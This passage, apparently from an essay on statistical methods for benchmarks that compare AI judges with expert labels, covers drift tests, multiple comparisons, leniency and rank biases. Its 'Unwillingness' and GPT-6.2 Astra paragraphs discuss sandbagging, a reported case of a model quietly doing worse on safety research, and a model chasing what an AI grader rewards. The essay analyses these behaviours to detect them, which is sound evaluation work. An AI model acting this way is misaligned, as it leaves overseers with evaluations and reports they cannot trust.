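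Other evaluations have the same problem. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times per model, giving 468 pairs of results. Its design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, the 468 pairs carry as much information as about 38 independent pairs, barely more than one per task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The paper avoids one source of this error by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. A TASTE user could likewise resample whole proposals.

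### Comparing two versions of a model

Drift is usually smaller than the gap between a model and the experts, so it takes more data to find. Suppose an old version agrees with the experts 60% of the time and a new one 55%. If each version judges its own random sample of pairs, the number needed per version, for 80% power at the 5% level, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

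If both versions judge the same pairs, most of the luck cancels out, because a pair that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. What matters then is the flip rate $f$, the share of pairs on which one version matches the label and the other does not:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times f}{0.05^2}.$$

With $f = 0.20$ this comes to about 630 pairs.

| Drop from 60% | Pairs per version, separate samples | Same pairs, 20% flipped |
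|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,500 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 630 |
| 10 points | 385 | 157 |
| 15 points | 170 | 70 |

With TASTE's 92 pairs, a paired comparison would reliably detect only drops of about 13 points or more, and that figure does not adjust for repeated proposals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation before running an evaluation and works through an example with a three-point difference.

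*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies McNemar's test to models that engineers have altered to run more cheaply. When accuracy is near 50% and a tenth of the outcomes flip, an analyst who ignores the pairing overestimates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 and may dismiss a real decline as noise. In one case, a version of Llama 3.1 lost only 0.79 points of accuracy across several large benchmarks, and the paired test still gave a p-value of about 0.00002. Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing items that are unlikely to flip, since they add cost but no information. That makes sense for a slightly compressed model but is riskier for a new generation, which may answer differently on items that the old version answered consistently.

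Overall scores are not enough for this test, because the same scores can give different p-values. Fable 5 scored 48% on TASTE at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, or about 44 pairs against 55. If only the highest setting was right on 14 pairs and only the lowest on 3, the p-value would be 0.01. If those counts were 26 and 15, it would be 0.12. Others can tell these cases apart if the benchmark publishes each model's answer to each item.

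McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out. If a new version starts agreeing with the experts on 20 pairs and stops agreeing on 20 others, its overall agreement stays the same. Comparing the two versions' judgements directly can reveal such changes, as long as one knows how much a single version varies between runs. In Zhang and Yang's repeat runs, the two rankings from a single version had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 to 0.82, except for the old Mistral version, which had a tau of 0.34. In all three model families, tau was lower between the old and new versions than between repeat runs of either one.

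Detecting a general shift towards harshness or leniency takes far fewer items, if the model gives ratings. Zhang and Yang needed only 48 proposals to show that GPT-5.5 rated more strictly than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations with an interval from 0.32 to 0.57. The shift was 0.73 on their larger pool, so the small set underestimated it, probably because its proposals were not typical of the pool.

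### Many models and repeated looks

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for about 1 in 20 models that are only guessing. If 19 such models each take the test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With this correction, a model would need to score about 66% on TASTE to be distinguished from guessing, and none of the 19 models did.

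The correction should also cover unplanned comparisons. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, when it could see those questions. This is more than three standard errors above chance, but it is the highest of 76 figures in a breakdown by model, type of pair and prompt. If all 76 came from guessing, at least one would be this extreme roughly one time in ten.

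Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, also less strict, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a monitor who can tolerate a few. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to all pairwise comparisons of models, which number 171 for 19 models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only with both pairing and a correction of this kind.

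Zhang and Yang's Gemma result shows why correcting for multiple tests is useful. The new version looked stricter on their 48 selected proposals (p = 0.045), but the difference was not significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over 11 tests. On the larger pool, the shift was only a third as big and could have been zero.

This problem is worse for companies that monitor a judge continuously, because they test again whenever new data arrive. Li simulated the common practice of running a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after each observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

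Li's alternative works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar. Each time the judge re-scores a human-labeled item, the gambler bets some of the money that the gap between score and label has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check as often as it likes and raise the alarm when the gambler reaches 20 dollars. Li sets a higher threshold when the monitor covers several rubrics at once.

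### What has to stay the same

A difference between two scores is evidence of a changed model only if the rest of the test stayed the same. Reasoning effort may have changed Fable 5's score by 12 points. Prompt wording also affects scores. Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE when asked to predict a particular researcher's rating and 62% when asked for its own judgement. Many models' answers also vary from run to run. When Baig and colleagues repeated a question with the proposals in the same order, the stated probability changed by 3 to 19 points on average, depending on the model.

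The test software can matter more than any of these. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on an ARC Prize benchmark with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

The test also needs a fixed rule for handling refusals. When Fable 5 declined one of TASTE's questions, Baig and colleagues used its answer to the same pair in the other order. If that was missing, they used its answer at lower effort, and if that was missing too, they used Opus 4.8's answer. The rule affected only 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt, but if a later version refused more often, more of its score would come from another model's answers.

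A change can be hard to interpret even when everything else is kept fixed, as one dispute shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. With 500 questions, sampling error cannot explain changes this large, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

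Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in Chen and colleagues' test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Given these results, a test with equal numbers of primes and composites would have scored both versions near 50%. Their composites had no factors below 30, so the answers might have been different for easier ones. They made a similar objection to the coding test, where the share of programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

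Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence that GPT-4's capability had declined, but they said its behaviour had changed enough to break products built on it. A human-anchored benchmark can also make a change in behaviour look like a change in capability. Suppose experts rejected 90% of a set of proposals. A model that rejects everything scores 90%, and a new version that accepts everything scores 10%. The model's judgements have drifted, but neither version can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Reporting agreement separately for the proposals experts accepted and those they rejected would make this obvious.

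### Asking the experts again

Even a perfectly controlled comparison uses labels that can go out of date. TASTE's researchers gave their ratings between March and June 2026, with instructions to judge as though it were 1 February and to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered. If somebody later publishes the study that one of the proposals describes, a newer model whose training data includes it might mark the proposal down. The experts probably would too if they rated it again, but the model's answers would count as misses against the old labels. If the proposal is one of the four that appear ten times, this could lower the model's score by up to 11 points.

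Fixed labels cannot show whether the model or expert opinion has changed, so experts need to give new ratings from time to time. These will differ from the old ones even if no one's opinion has changed, because experts' ratings are also noisy. If a panel reverses 15 of 92 preferences after a year, this is evidence of a change in opinion only if the same panel would reverse clearly fewer after, say, two weeks.

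The items can also go out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with humans that can happen even when the judge stays the same, because users begin to send it different cases. Re-scoring a fixed set of items cannot reveal this.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that renews both items and labels. Each week at least three people label about 300 new texts, with extra weight on recent additions to the catalogue. The company compares the judge and each person with the majority label, and retunes the judge if its agreement falls outside the range typical of the people. The judge's agreement stayed within that range throughout a large online trial. The weekly reviews still found recurring faults that the agreement scores had not revealed, and the company revises its labelling guidelines in response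 to such patterns.

When a benchmark uses new items every week, this week's sample cannot be paired with last week's. With 300 items, a drop of five points from one week to the next would usually go unnoticed. The range of acceptable scores also widens when the human raters disagree more, so a decline in the judge can be missed in a week with harder items. A benchmark builder can get some of the advantages of both fixed and new items by keeping a core of several hundred items for paired comparisons between versions and adding a smaller, freshly labelled set each time.

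## Which biases a ranking reveals and which it hides

A benchmark with thousands of items and fresh labels can still miss a large divergence if its formula does not respond to that kind of difference. In the example with five proposals, adding a point to every rating left tau, rho and Pearson correlation unchanged. Replacing every rating $x$ with $g(x)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, keeps the items in the same order, so the ranking measures (tau, rho and pair agreement) stay the same. Pearson correlation stays the same only if $g(x) = a + bx$ with $b$ positive.

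| Measure | What can change without affecting it |
|---|---|
| Pair agreement, tau, rho | Any shift or stretch that keeps the order |
| Pearson correlation | A uniform shift or a uniform rescaling |
| Cohen's kappa | Ratings that move but stay within their category |
| Mean absolute error | The direction of the errors |
| Mean signed difference | Errors in opposite directions that cancel |

### Leniency that keeps the order

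In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models each explained which kinds of merchant carry a high risk of fraud and disputed payments, then scored all five explanations out of 10. Twenty-six experts from the payments industry scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written each one. The two rankings largely matched, but the models' scores were 0.46 points higher on average, and higher than the experts' in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and explanation. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the explanations from the models judging them only reduced the gap to 0.43.

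A gap of 0.46 is 40% of the range of the experts' averages for the five explanations, which ran from 7.73 to 8.88 on a ten-point scale. If a company accepted explanations that scored at least 8.5, two would pass on the experts' averages. If 0.46 were added to each average, four would pass, and the ranking would be the same.

Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed this leniency. Wang and colleagues also measured how far each judge's score was from the mean of the other four judges. For any one explanation, these five differences sum to zero, so they cannot show a leniency that all the models share. On this measure, GPT-5.1 seemed to underrate its own explanation by 0.33 points, but its score was within 0.01 of the human experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own by 0.77 points compared with the other models and by 1.14 compared with the experts.

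In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) report both a ranking measure and a measure of leniency. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Three legal experts and ten models each rated every excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was that the system complied with an article of the EU's AI Act. The table compares five of the models with the median expert rating. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

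| Model | Spearman's rho | Weighted kappa | Mean signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.842 | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.838 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| o3 mini | 0.798 | 0.624 | +0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.779 | 0.772 | −0.15 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have nearly the same rho, but GPT-4o is about half a point more lenient. o3 mini has a higher rho than Claude Sonnet 4, although it rated 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7% lower. A regulator who relied on o3 mini would clear many systems that the lawyers doubted.

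It is unclear whether o3 mini has diverged, because a model diverges only if it departs from the consensus by more than a competent individual expert does. Two of the six experts were also biased, by −0.92 and +0.60 points, and o3 mini's bias of +0.74 is only slightly larger than that of the more lenient expert.

Leniency is also hard to remove. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its leniency fell but its other three measures, including rho, got worse. Subtracting a constant from its ratings would not change rho, but it would correct the best excerpts too much and the others too little. Nearly a third of the experts' individual ratings were already 5, and the model cannot rate higher than that, so its leniency must be larger than average on the other excerpts.

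### Leniency or poor discrimination

A model may pass too many weak proposals because its pass mark is too low or because it cannot tell which ones are weak. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both in *SoundnessBench*. They extracted 1,099 research proposals, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They excluded papers with middling soundness scores or large disagreements between reviewers, and used the scores to label 641 proposals sound and 458 unsound. Twelve models classified the proposals, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict prompt that told them to answer "unsound" unless the proposal was clearly strong.

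| Average of 12 models | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals passed | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound proposals passed | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Difference | 17.8 points | 16.3 points |

With the standard prompt, the models were far too lenient. The strict prompt removed the leniency, but the gap between the pass rates for sound and unsound proposals hardly changed, so on average the models were no better at telling the two apart. The effect varied a lot by model. The gap grew from 25 to 39 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but fell from 39 points to zero for GPT-5.4, which rejected every proposal under the strict prompt.

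Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. It was about 64% with the standard prompt, and a model that passed everything would have scored 58%.

The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect disappointing results rather than a bad plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still passed 64.8% of the proposals the researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some labels are noisy, but noise could hardly explain most of such a high pass rate.

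A benchmark made of pairs, such as TASTE, cannot detect this leniency. A model that rates nearly every proposal excellent can still choose the better one in each pair and get a perfect score. A laboratory that used this model to decide which proposals to fund would fund nearly all of them.

### A group that moves down the list

A ranking reveals a bias against one kind of item because the bias changes the order, but a summary statistic can make the change look harmless. In this invented example, experts and a model rank ten proposals, eight experimental (A) and two theoretical (B).

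| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A1 | A2 | **B1** | **B2** | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | A7 | A8 |
| Model | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | **B1** | **B2** | A6 | A7 | A8 |

The model moves both theoretical proposals down three places and otherwise keeps the experts' order. Each of the two falls behind A3, A4 and A5, so the model reverses six of the 45 pairs. The squared differences in rank sum to 30. Therefore

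$$\tau = \frac{39 - 6}{45} \approx 0.73, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.82.$$

A funder supporting the top five proposals would fund both theoretical ones using the experts' ranking and neither using the model's, even though most readers would say the two rankings agree well.

Another model might keep the experts' first six places and reverse the last four. This reverses six pairs, so its tau is again 0.73, and its rho is 0.88. It would fund the same five proposals as the experts. Tau counts every reversed pair equally, wherever it occurs in the list and whichever kinds of item it involves, so both models get the same tau.

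Two proposals are weak evidence of a bias against theory. If the labels A and B were unrelated to the model's ranking, the two proposals it moved down would both be theoretical about 2% of the time (1 in 45). An analyst who tried several groupings before finding this one would also have to correct for multiple comparisons.

### Agreement between groups but not within them

In the funding example, the model agreed perfectly with the experts within each group but disagreed about how the groups compare. A model can score just as well by agreeing about how the groups compare and disagreeing within them. Suppose experts rank ten questions, five medical and five trivia, by how much harm a wrong answer would do, and they put all the medical questions first. A model also puts the medical questions first but orders the questions within each group at random.

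Suppose a model ranks five medical questions above five trivia questions because medical errors matter more, but orders the questions within each group at random. It gets all 25 pairs with one question from each group right, and on average half of the 20 pairs within groups. Its tau averages 0.56 and its rho 0.76, which is almost as high as the rho of 0.82 for the model that demoted the theoretical proposals. Yet it would be useless for deciding which medical questions need a doctor's review.

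*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes some wrong answers more than others. Several models estimated how much harm a mistake on each of 15,000 questions would do by repeatedly looking at four questions and choosing the most and least harmful to get wrong. Twenty-five graduate students did the same for 1,500 of the questions, and the two rankings had a rho of 0.71. But the questions came from 18 sources, including medical exams, legal tasks and school mathematics, so the models and the students might have agreed only about which sources had high-stakes questions.

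Lei and colleagues tested this by dividing the 1,500 questions into 38 groups, according to their source and whether they had an answer. They then shuffled the models' scores within each group and recalculated rho. This removes agreement about individual questions while keeping any agreement about the groups. None of the 9,999 shuffles produced a rho as high as 0.71, which gives a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest that this number of shuffles allows.

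So the agreement did extend to individual questions. The p-value does not show how strong the agreement within groups was, because with 1,500 questions even weak agreement could pass the test. The average rho of the shuffled rankings would be more informative. Knowing the group would account for most of the 0.71 if that average were 0.65, but very little if it were 0.2.

Pooling results across domains can also hide poor agreement in one of them, which could mislead someone choosing a model for that domain. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence, such as the records of an accident. Domain experts and an AI judge each compared 1,500 pairs of outputs, and the researchers turned each set of comparisons into a ranking of the models. The two rankings had a tau of 0.90 overall and 0.97 in finance, but only 0.53 in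 biomedicine. Assuming no ties, the experts and the judge agreed on the order of about 98% of pairs of models in finance and about 77% in biomedicine.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the biomedical result to noise that arises because the field is interdisciplinary. They had only two or three annotators per domain, so noise among the experts is plausible. The biomedical cases may also have been weaker. When experts checked 20 cases from each domain, all of the finance cases met every quality criterion, but only 80% of the biomedical ones did. Even if both explanations are right, the judge may also know less about biology.

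Even the 0.97 applies to a ranking of whole models, which is based on many comparisons of each. Random errors in single comparisons largely cancel out, so an AI judge can rank the models almost exactly as experts do while often disagreeing with them about individual pairs of hypotheses.

### Taking TASTE apart

Each model's TASTE score averages over both orders of the two proposals and over two versions of the prompt, one with the questions the proposals were written for and one without them. Baig and colleagues also publish the separate results, which show two biases that the overall score hides.

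Each model outputs a probability that one proposal is the preferred one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, this probability changed by an average of 25 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4 points for Fable 5. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for 16 of the 25 points for Qwen3.7-Max and all 4 for Fable 5. Order therefore affected Qwen3.7-Max but had no visible effect on Fable 5.

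Averaging over both orders keeps the arrangement of the pairs from raising or lowering a model's score by chance, but it also gives a model that always chooses the first proposal a score of exactly 50%, the same as random guessing. Across the 19 models, those with larger swings between the two orders tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), so some low scores may come from sensitivity to position rather than different judgments about research.

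The second bias concerns the motivating question. Of TASTE's 92 pairs, 74 compare proposals for different questions and the other 18 compare proposals for the same question. The table gives the share of labels matched for each type of pair. Its middle row averages the published figures for all 19 models.

| | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
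|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 69% | 61% | 31% | 47% |
| All models | 54% | 54% | 33% | 47% |
| Held-out researchers | 76% | – | 82% | – |

Fable 5's overall 60% combines 69%, which is close to the researchers' agreement, and 31%, which is far below it. The models did worst when both proposals answered the same question, although researchers agreed with the labels slightly more often in those cases.

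Guessing would average 50%, so a score of 33% suggests the models tended to prefer the proposal the researcher had marked down. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, since one model's score on them has a standard error of about 12 points and all 19 models judged the same pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' average by 14 points on the same-question pairs and left it unchanged on the others. This is better evidence because it compares scores on the same pairs.

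Baig and colleagues attribute this to the models paying too much attention to how well a proposal answers its question. The researchers and the models had the same rubric, with instructions not to focus on this. But an AI classifier found that the question drove 42% of the models' written justifications for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Removing the cause of the bias only brought the models back to about the level of guessing, at 47%.

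Same-question pairs make up a fifth of TASTE, so this bias lowers a model's score only slightly. It could affect a user much more, such as a research manager who asks for ideas on one problem and then has a model choose among them, because every pair the model compares is then a same-question pair.

The models also seem to value different things from the researchers. Five models rated which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. Their importance ratings correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated weakly or negatively with their own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12) and more strongly with the labels (0.36 to 0.51). The models could apparently recognise the novelty that the researchers rewarded, but gave it little weight in their own choices. The importance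 figures are less convincing, since a model may call a proposal important because it already prefers it.

### Checks for each bias

The mean signed difference detects overall leniency if the benchmark collects ratings as well as choices. The benchmark should also report it for each group of items, because a model that is a point too generous to one group and a point too harsh to another of equal size has an overall difference of zero. With ranks, the overall difference is always zero, so only the group figures are informative. In the funding example, the theoretical proposals fall by three places on average and the experimental ones rise by 0.75.

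Results by group need to include both the agreement with experts within each group and the group's average shift in rank. A model that can tell medical questions from trivia but shuffles the medical questions among themselves would have an average shift of zero, so only the agreement within the group would detect the error. Agreement within groups would be perfect for a model that ranked all the theoretical proposals lower but kept their order, so the average shift is needed to detect that bias.

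If people will act only on the best items, the builder should also report how many of the experts' top $k$ are in the model's top $k$. In the funding example, the overlap is three out of five. Two random selections of five from ten would share 2.5 on average, so a model with a rho of 0.82 did barely better than chance at choosing what to fund. With so few items, the overlap is a crude measure, and a single close call at the boundary can change it.

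To detect order effects, the builder can show the model each pair of proposals in both orders and record how often it picks the one shown first. A rate well above or below 50% reveals a preference for a position. A rate near 50% can still hide order effects, since the model may favour the first position in some pairs and the second in others. The builder should therefore also count how often the choice changes when the order is reversed, and compare that with how often it changes when the same order is repeated.

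These checks all split the data, so the builder has to plan for them when choosing the items. A benchmark needs about 50 independent pairs of one kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model's agreement on that kind is 20 points away from guessing, but TASTE has 18 same-question pairs.

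## What a score says about the model

These checks can show a builder where a model's answers differ from the experts', but not why. A model may score low because it cannot detect what the experts notice, misread the task, judges by other criteria or is deliberately underperforming. Interpreting a low score as divergence therefore assumes that the model understood the task and gave its own judgement. A high score can also mislead, since a model may predict what experts will prefer without sharing the preference.

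### More effort and more instructions

Instructions should help a model that scores low because it lacks information about what the experts were judging, while more reasoning should help one that has that information but hasn't worked out the answer. Baig and colleagues varied both the instructions and the amount of reasoning on TASTE.

Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It gained as much when it rated one proposal at a time, from 46% to 58%, and it also improved on the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals. No other model improved with effort in both formats. Fable 5's gains were all measured on the same small set of proposals, so luck could have contributed to each. Still, a low-effort score probably understates how well Fable 5 can match the experts.

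Baig and colleagues tested instructions by giving models the researchers' rubric, examples of the researchers' ratings on other questions, both, or neither. The last row averages the published figures for all 19 models.

| Labels matched | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
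| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| All 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric raised 15 of the 19 scores. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each gained about 15 points, so without it they probably misunderstood what the researchers were looking for. But TASTE's main results already include the rubric, so missing instructions cannot explain why most models still score near 50%.

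Adding examples to the rubric raised 12 scores and lowered six. The models' written justifications suggest that they used the examples to find crude rules about each researcher. One justification based the model's choice on a researcher's tendency to give mostly 3s and dislike of projects built on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues therefore left examples out of the main test. With examples, Kimi K3 reached 66%, but this is the highest of 76 such figures and is probably partly due to luck.

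### Discussion for the experts but not the models

The researchers discussed the proposals with a partner before finalizing their scores, but the models had no partner. Critics of the study objected that this made the comparison unfair, especially since the researchers barely agreed with one another before the discussions.

The team replied that varying a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to give it extra thought than using a simple script that imitates two people talking, because a good reasoning model should use its thinking budget more efficiently than the script would. They also accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models perform worse than pairs of researchers do after discussion.

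This reply is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model matches expert consensus. The experts' considered opinion is the right target even if the model had less help than they did. But the comparison doesn't show that a model judges proposals worse than a researcher working alone. To test that, one could compare the outside researchers' scores from before the discussion with TASTE's labels. If those solo scores matched only 60% of the labels, Fable 5 would be doing as well as a lone researcher.

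Both sides also worked quickly. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, and the models could not search for earlier work. Either a model or a researcher might judge novelty differently after looking up the literature.

### Different criteria

The five models whose novelty ratings tracked the researchers' labels seem to have had information that they didn't use. The correlation was typically about 0.4. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a model that simply chose the proposal it rated more novel might have scored about 66%, higher than any model in the main test.

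That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because it picks out a useful attribute after seeing the labels. It is still evidence against plain inability.

The models were right about at least one criterion, tractability. Both models and researchers tended to choose the proposal that the models considered harder to complete. The models' tractability ratings correlated negatively with the labels (−0.29 to −0.42) and, to a similar degree, with the models' own choices (−0.28 to −0.44).

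The prompt asked each model to predict a researcher's rating, so the choices show that the models misjudged what the researchers value. The choices don't show that the models care less about novelty than researchers do, because a model asked for its own opinion might have given novelty more weight.

How Baig and colleagues selected the proposals may also have lowered the scores. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals per question, and a grader based on the same model kept the best of each group of four. An AI agent, with human feedback, then chose three of the remaining 20, and an AI judge picked the best of ten polished versions of each. A model had therefore already removed many proposals that it could identify as weak before the researchers saw them.

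Models might therefore agree with researchers much more often on the original 80 proposals than on the final three. TASTE is a fair test of how well a model chooses among proposals that have already passed an AI filter, but a less useful guide to how well it would screen unfiltered ones.

### Scores below chance

A model whose answers are unrelated to the experts' preferences should match about half of the labels. If a model reliably matches only 30%, its answers must contain information about those preferences, because reversing the answers would match 70%. The natural explanation is that the model's answers depend on something the experts also consider, but in the opposite direction.

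A less interesting possibility is that the model reversed the answer format, giving the probability that the second proposal is better when the prompt asked about the first. Another is that it favors a quality that the experts don't care about but that happens to go with something they dislike in this set of items. The models' tendency to favor proposals that answer the question well, which lowered their scores on TASTE's same-question pairs, may be an example. The researchers may have had nothing against good answers but preferred more original proposals, which happened to answer the question less directly.

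Sarah Wang reran TASTE on newer models in November 2026. Two of them scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. How much Astra's result means depends on how far below chance it scored. A score in the forties would be consistent with guessing, and one in the high thirties might be too, after allowing for repeated proposals.

Even a score of 30% would mostly reflect the model's disagreement with the three researchers who supplied most of the labels. Before concluding that GPT-6.2 Astra has the opposite of expert taste, one would want to see the same result on new proposals labeled by other researchers.

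The August results contain a stronger case. On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched only 14 labels, or 27%. Guessing would produce a result this far from 50%, in either direction, about 0.1% of the time. If 19 models were guessing, the chance that at least one would get such a result is about 2%. Gemini also scored 30% on these pairs when asked for its own judgement, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the low score.

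This is suggestive, but those 52 pairs use at most 46 proposals, so the pairs overlap and the 2% figure is too low. Gemini also scored about 60% on the other 40 pairs, so it did not disagree with the researchers throughout. Somebody would need to identify what Gemini valued on the 52 pairs and test that on new items before calling it an opposite preference.

### Unwillingness

A model may also withhold the experts' answer when it could give it. Open refusals are easy to count, as with the few TASTE questions that Fable 5 declined, but hidden ones are much harder to detect. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on work framed as safety research and did not disclose this. An agreement score alone cannot distinguish hidden refusal from inability, because a model that deliberately answers at random gets the same 50% as one that doesn't know the answers.

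A model that tried to get every answer wrong would be easier to notice because it would score far below chance, which requires recognising the right answers. A more careful model would deliberately get wrong only some of the pairs it could judge correctly.

The builder could describe the same proposals once as safety research and once as ordinary machine learning research, without changing the technical content. This would give better evidence of whether a model is unable or unwilling to agree with the experts. If the model agreed with them more under the second description, inability could not fully explain its lower agreement under the first. This would not prove unwillingness, because the word "safety" may also lead a model to apply different criteria.

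GPT-6.2 Astra's score has more than one plausible explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which would favour misunderstanding as the explanation. But Mowshowitz also warns of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and says that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. These are a commentator's impressions of general use, not of TASTE, but they are a reason to test the model with clearer instructions and different framings before attributing its score to taste.

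### Predicting the experts or sharing their judgement

A benchmark builder can ask a model which proposal the experts would prefer or which one is better. A model may do well on one question and badly on the other.

| | Its own judgement matches the experts' | Its own judgement differs |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts the experts well | It shares their judgement, or repeats it when asked for its own | It knows the consensus and departs from it |
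| It predicts the experts badly | It agrees with them without knowing it | It misses what they see, or judges by other criteria and assumes they do too |

The top right cell is the clearest case of divergence. Suppose a model correctly predicts the experts' choice in 80 pairs out of 100, but its own choice matches theirs in only 60. In at least 20 pairs, it correctly predicts the experts' choice but chooses the other proposal, so misunderstanding and inability are poor explanations for those disagreements.

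With TASTE's main prompt, a model predicts one researcher's rating, and with the alternative prompt it gives its own judgement. The 19 models averaged 52% with either prompt. The changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, as one would expect if a quarter of each model's answers changed at random. The largest change was Opus 5's gain of 11 points, which is about as big as the largest of 19 random changes would typically be.

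So these averages show no sign that models know the researchers' preferences and reject them. But the two prompts may have been too similar to reveal such a pattern. Both included the researchers' rubric, so even the model's "own" judgement followed the experts' criteria. Without examples, the prediction prompt also describes the researchers as a group but not the taste of the one the model has to simulate, so the model could do little more than imagine a typical safety researcher.

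The effort results are weak evidence of a difference between the two prompts. More reasoning generally helped less when the prompt asked for the model's own judgement than when it asked for a prediction. Fable 5 reached 60% with either prompt at full effort, so if this pattern held for it, it did better at low effort when asked for its own view. Some of its gain from more reasoning on the prediction prompt may then have come from handling a more complicated task rather than from judging the proposals better.

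To separate prediction from judgement, a benchmark should publish both answers for every pair. It should also repeat each prompt to show how many changes come from ordinary variation between runs. One version of the own-judgement prompt could leave out the rubric, since a model that applies the experts' criteria only when asked may otherwise use different ones.

#### Choices in real work

A model's answers to either question may also differ from what it does when it chooses a project itself. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell well short in concrete ideas and the literature they cited.

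A model could do badly on this test and well on TASTE if it recognises good ideas but doesn't produce them, or if it produces good ideas that nobody happened to publish in 2026. Publications depend on funding and equipment as well as on what researchers think is worth doing, so a mismatch with publications is weaker evidence of divergence than a mismatch with a panel's stated preferences.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) moves further from stated preferences by having models design experiments and scoring the results. The most direct test for divergence would have the same model predict the panel's choice, state its own, and then allocate a limited budget among the proposals, using similar material for all three tasks. If the model named the experts' favourite but funded something else, that would reveal more than either its prediction or its stated choice alone.

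### Training on the anchors

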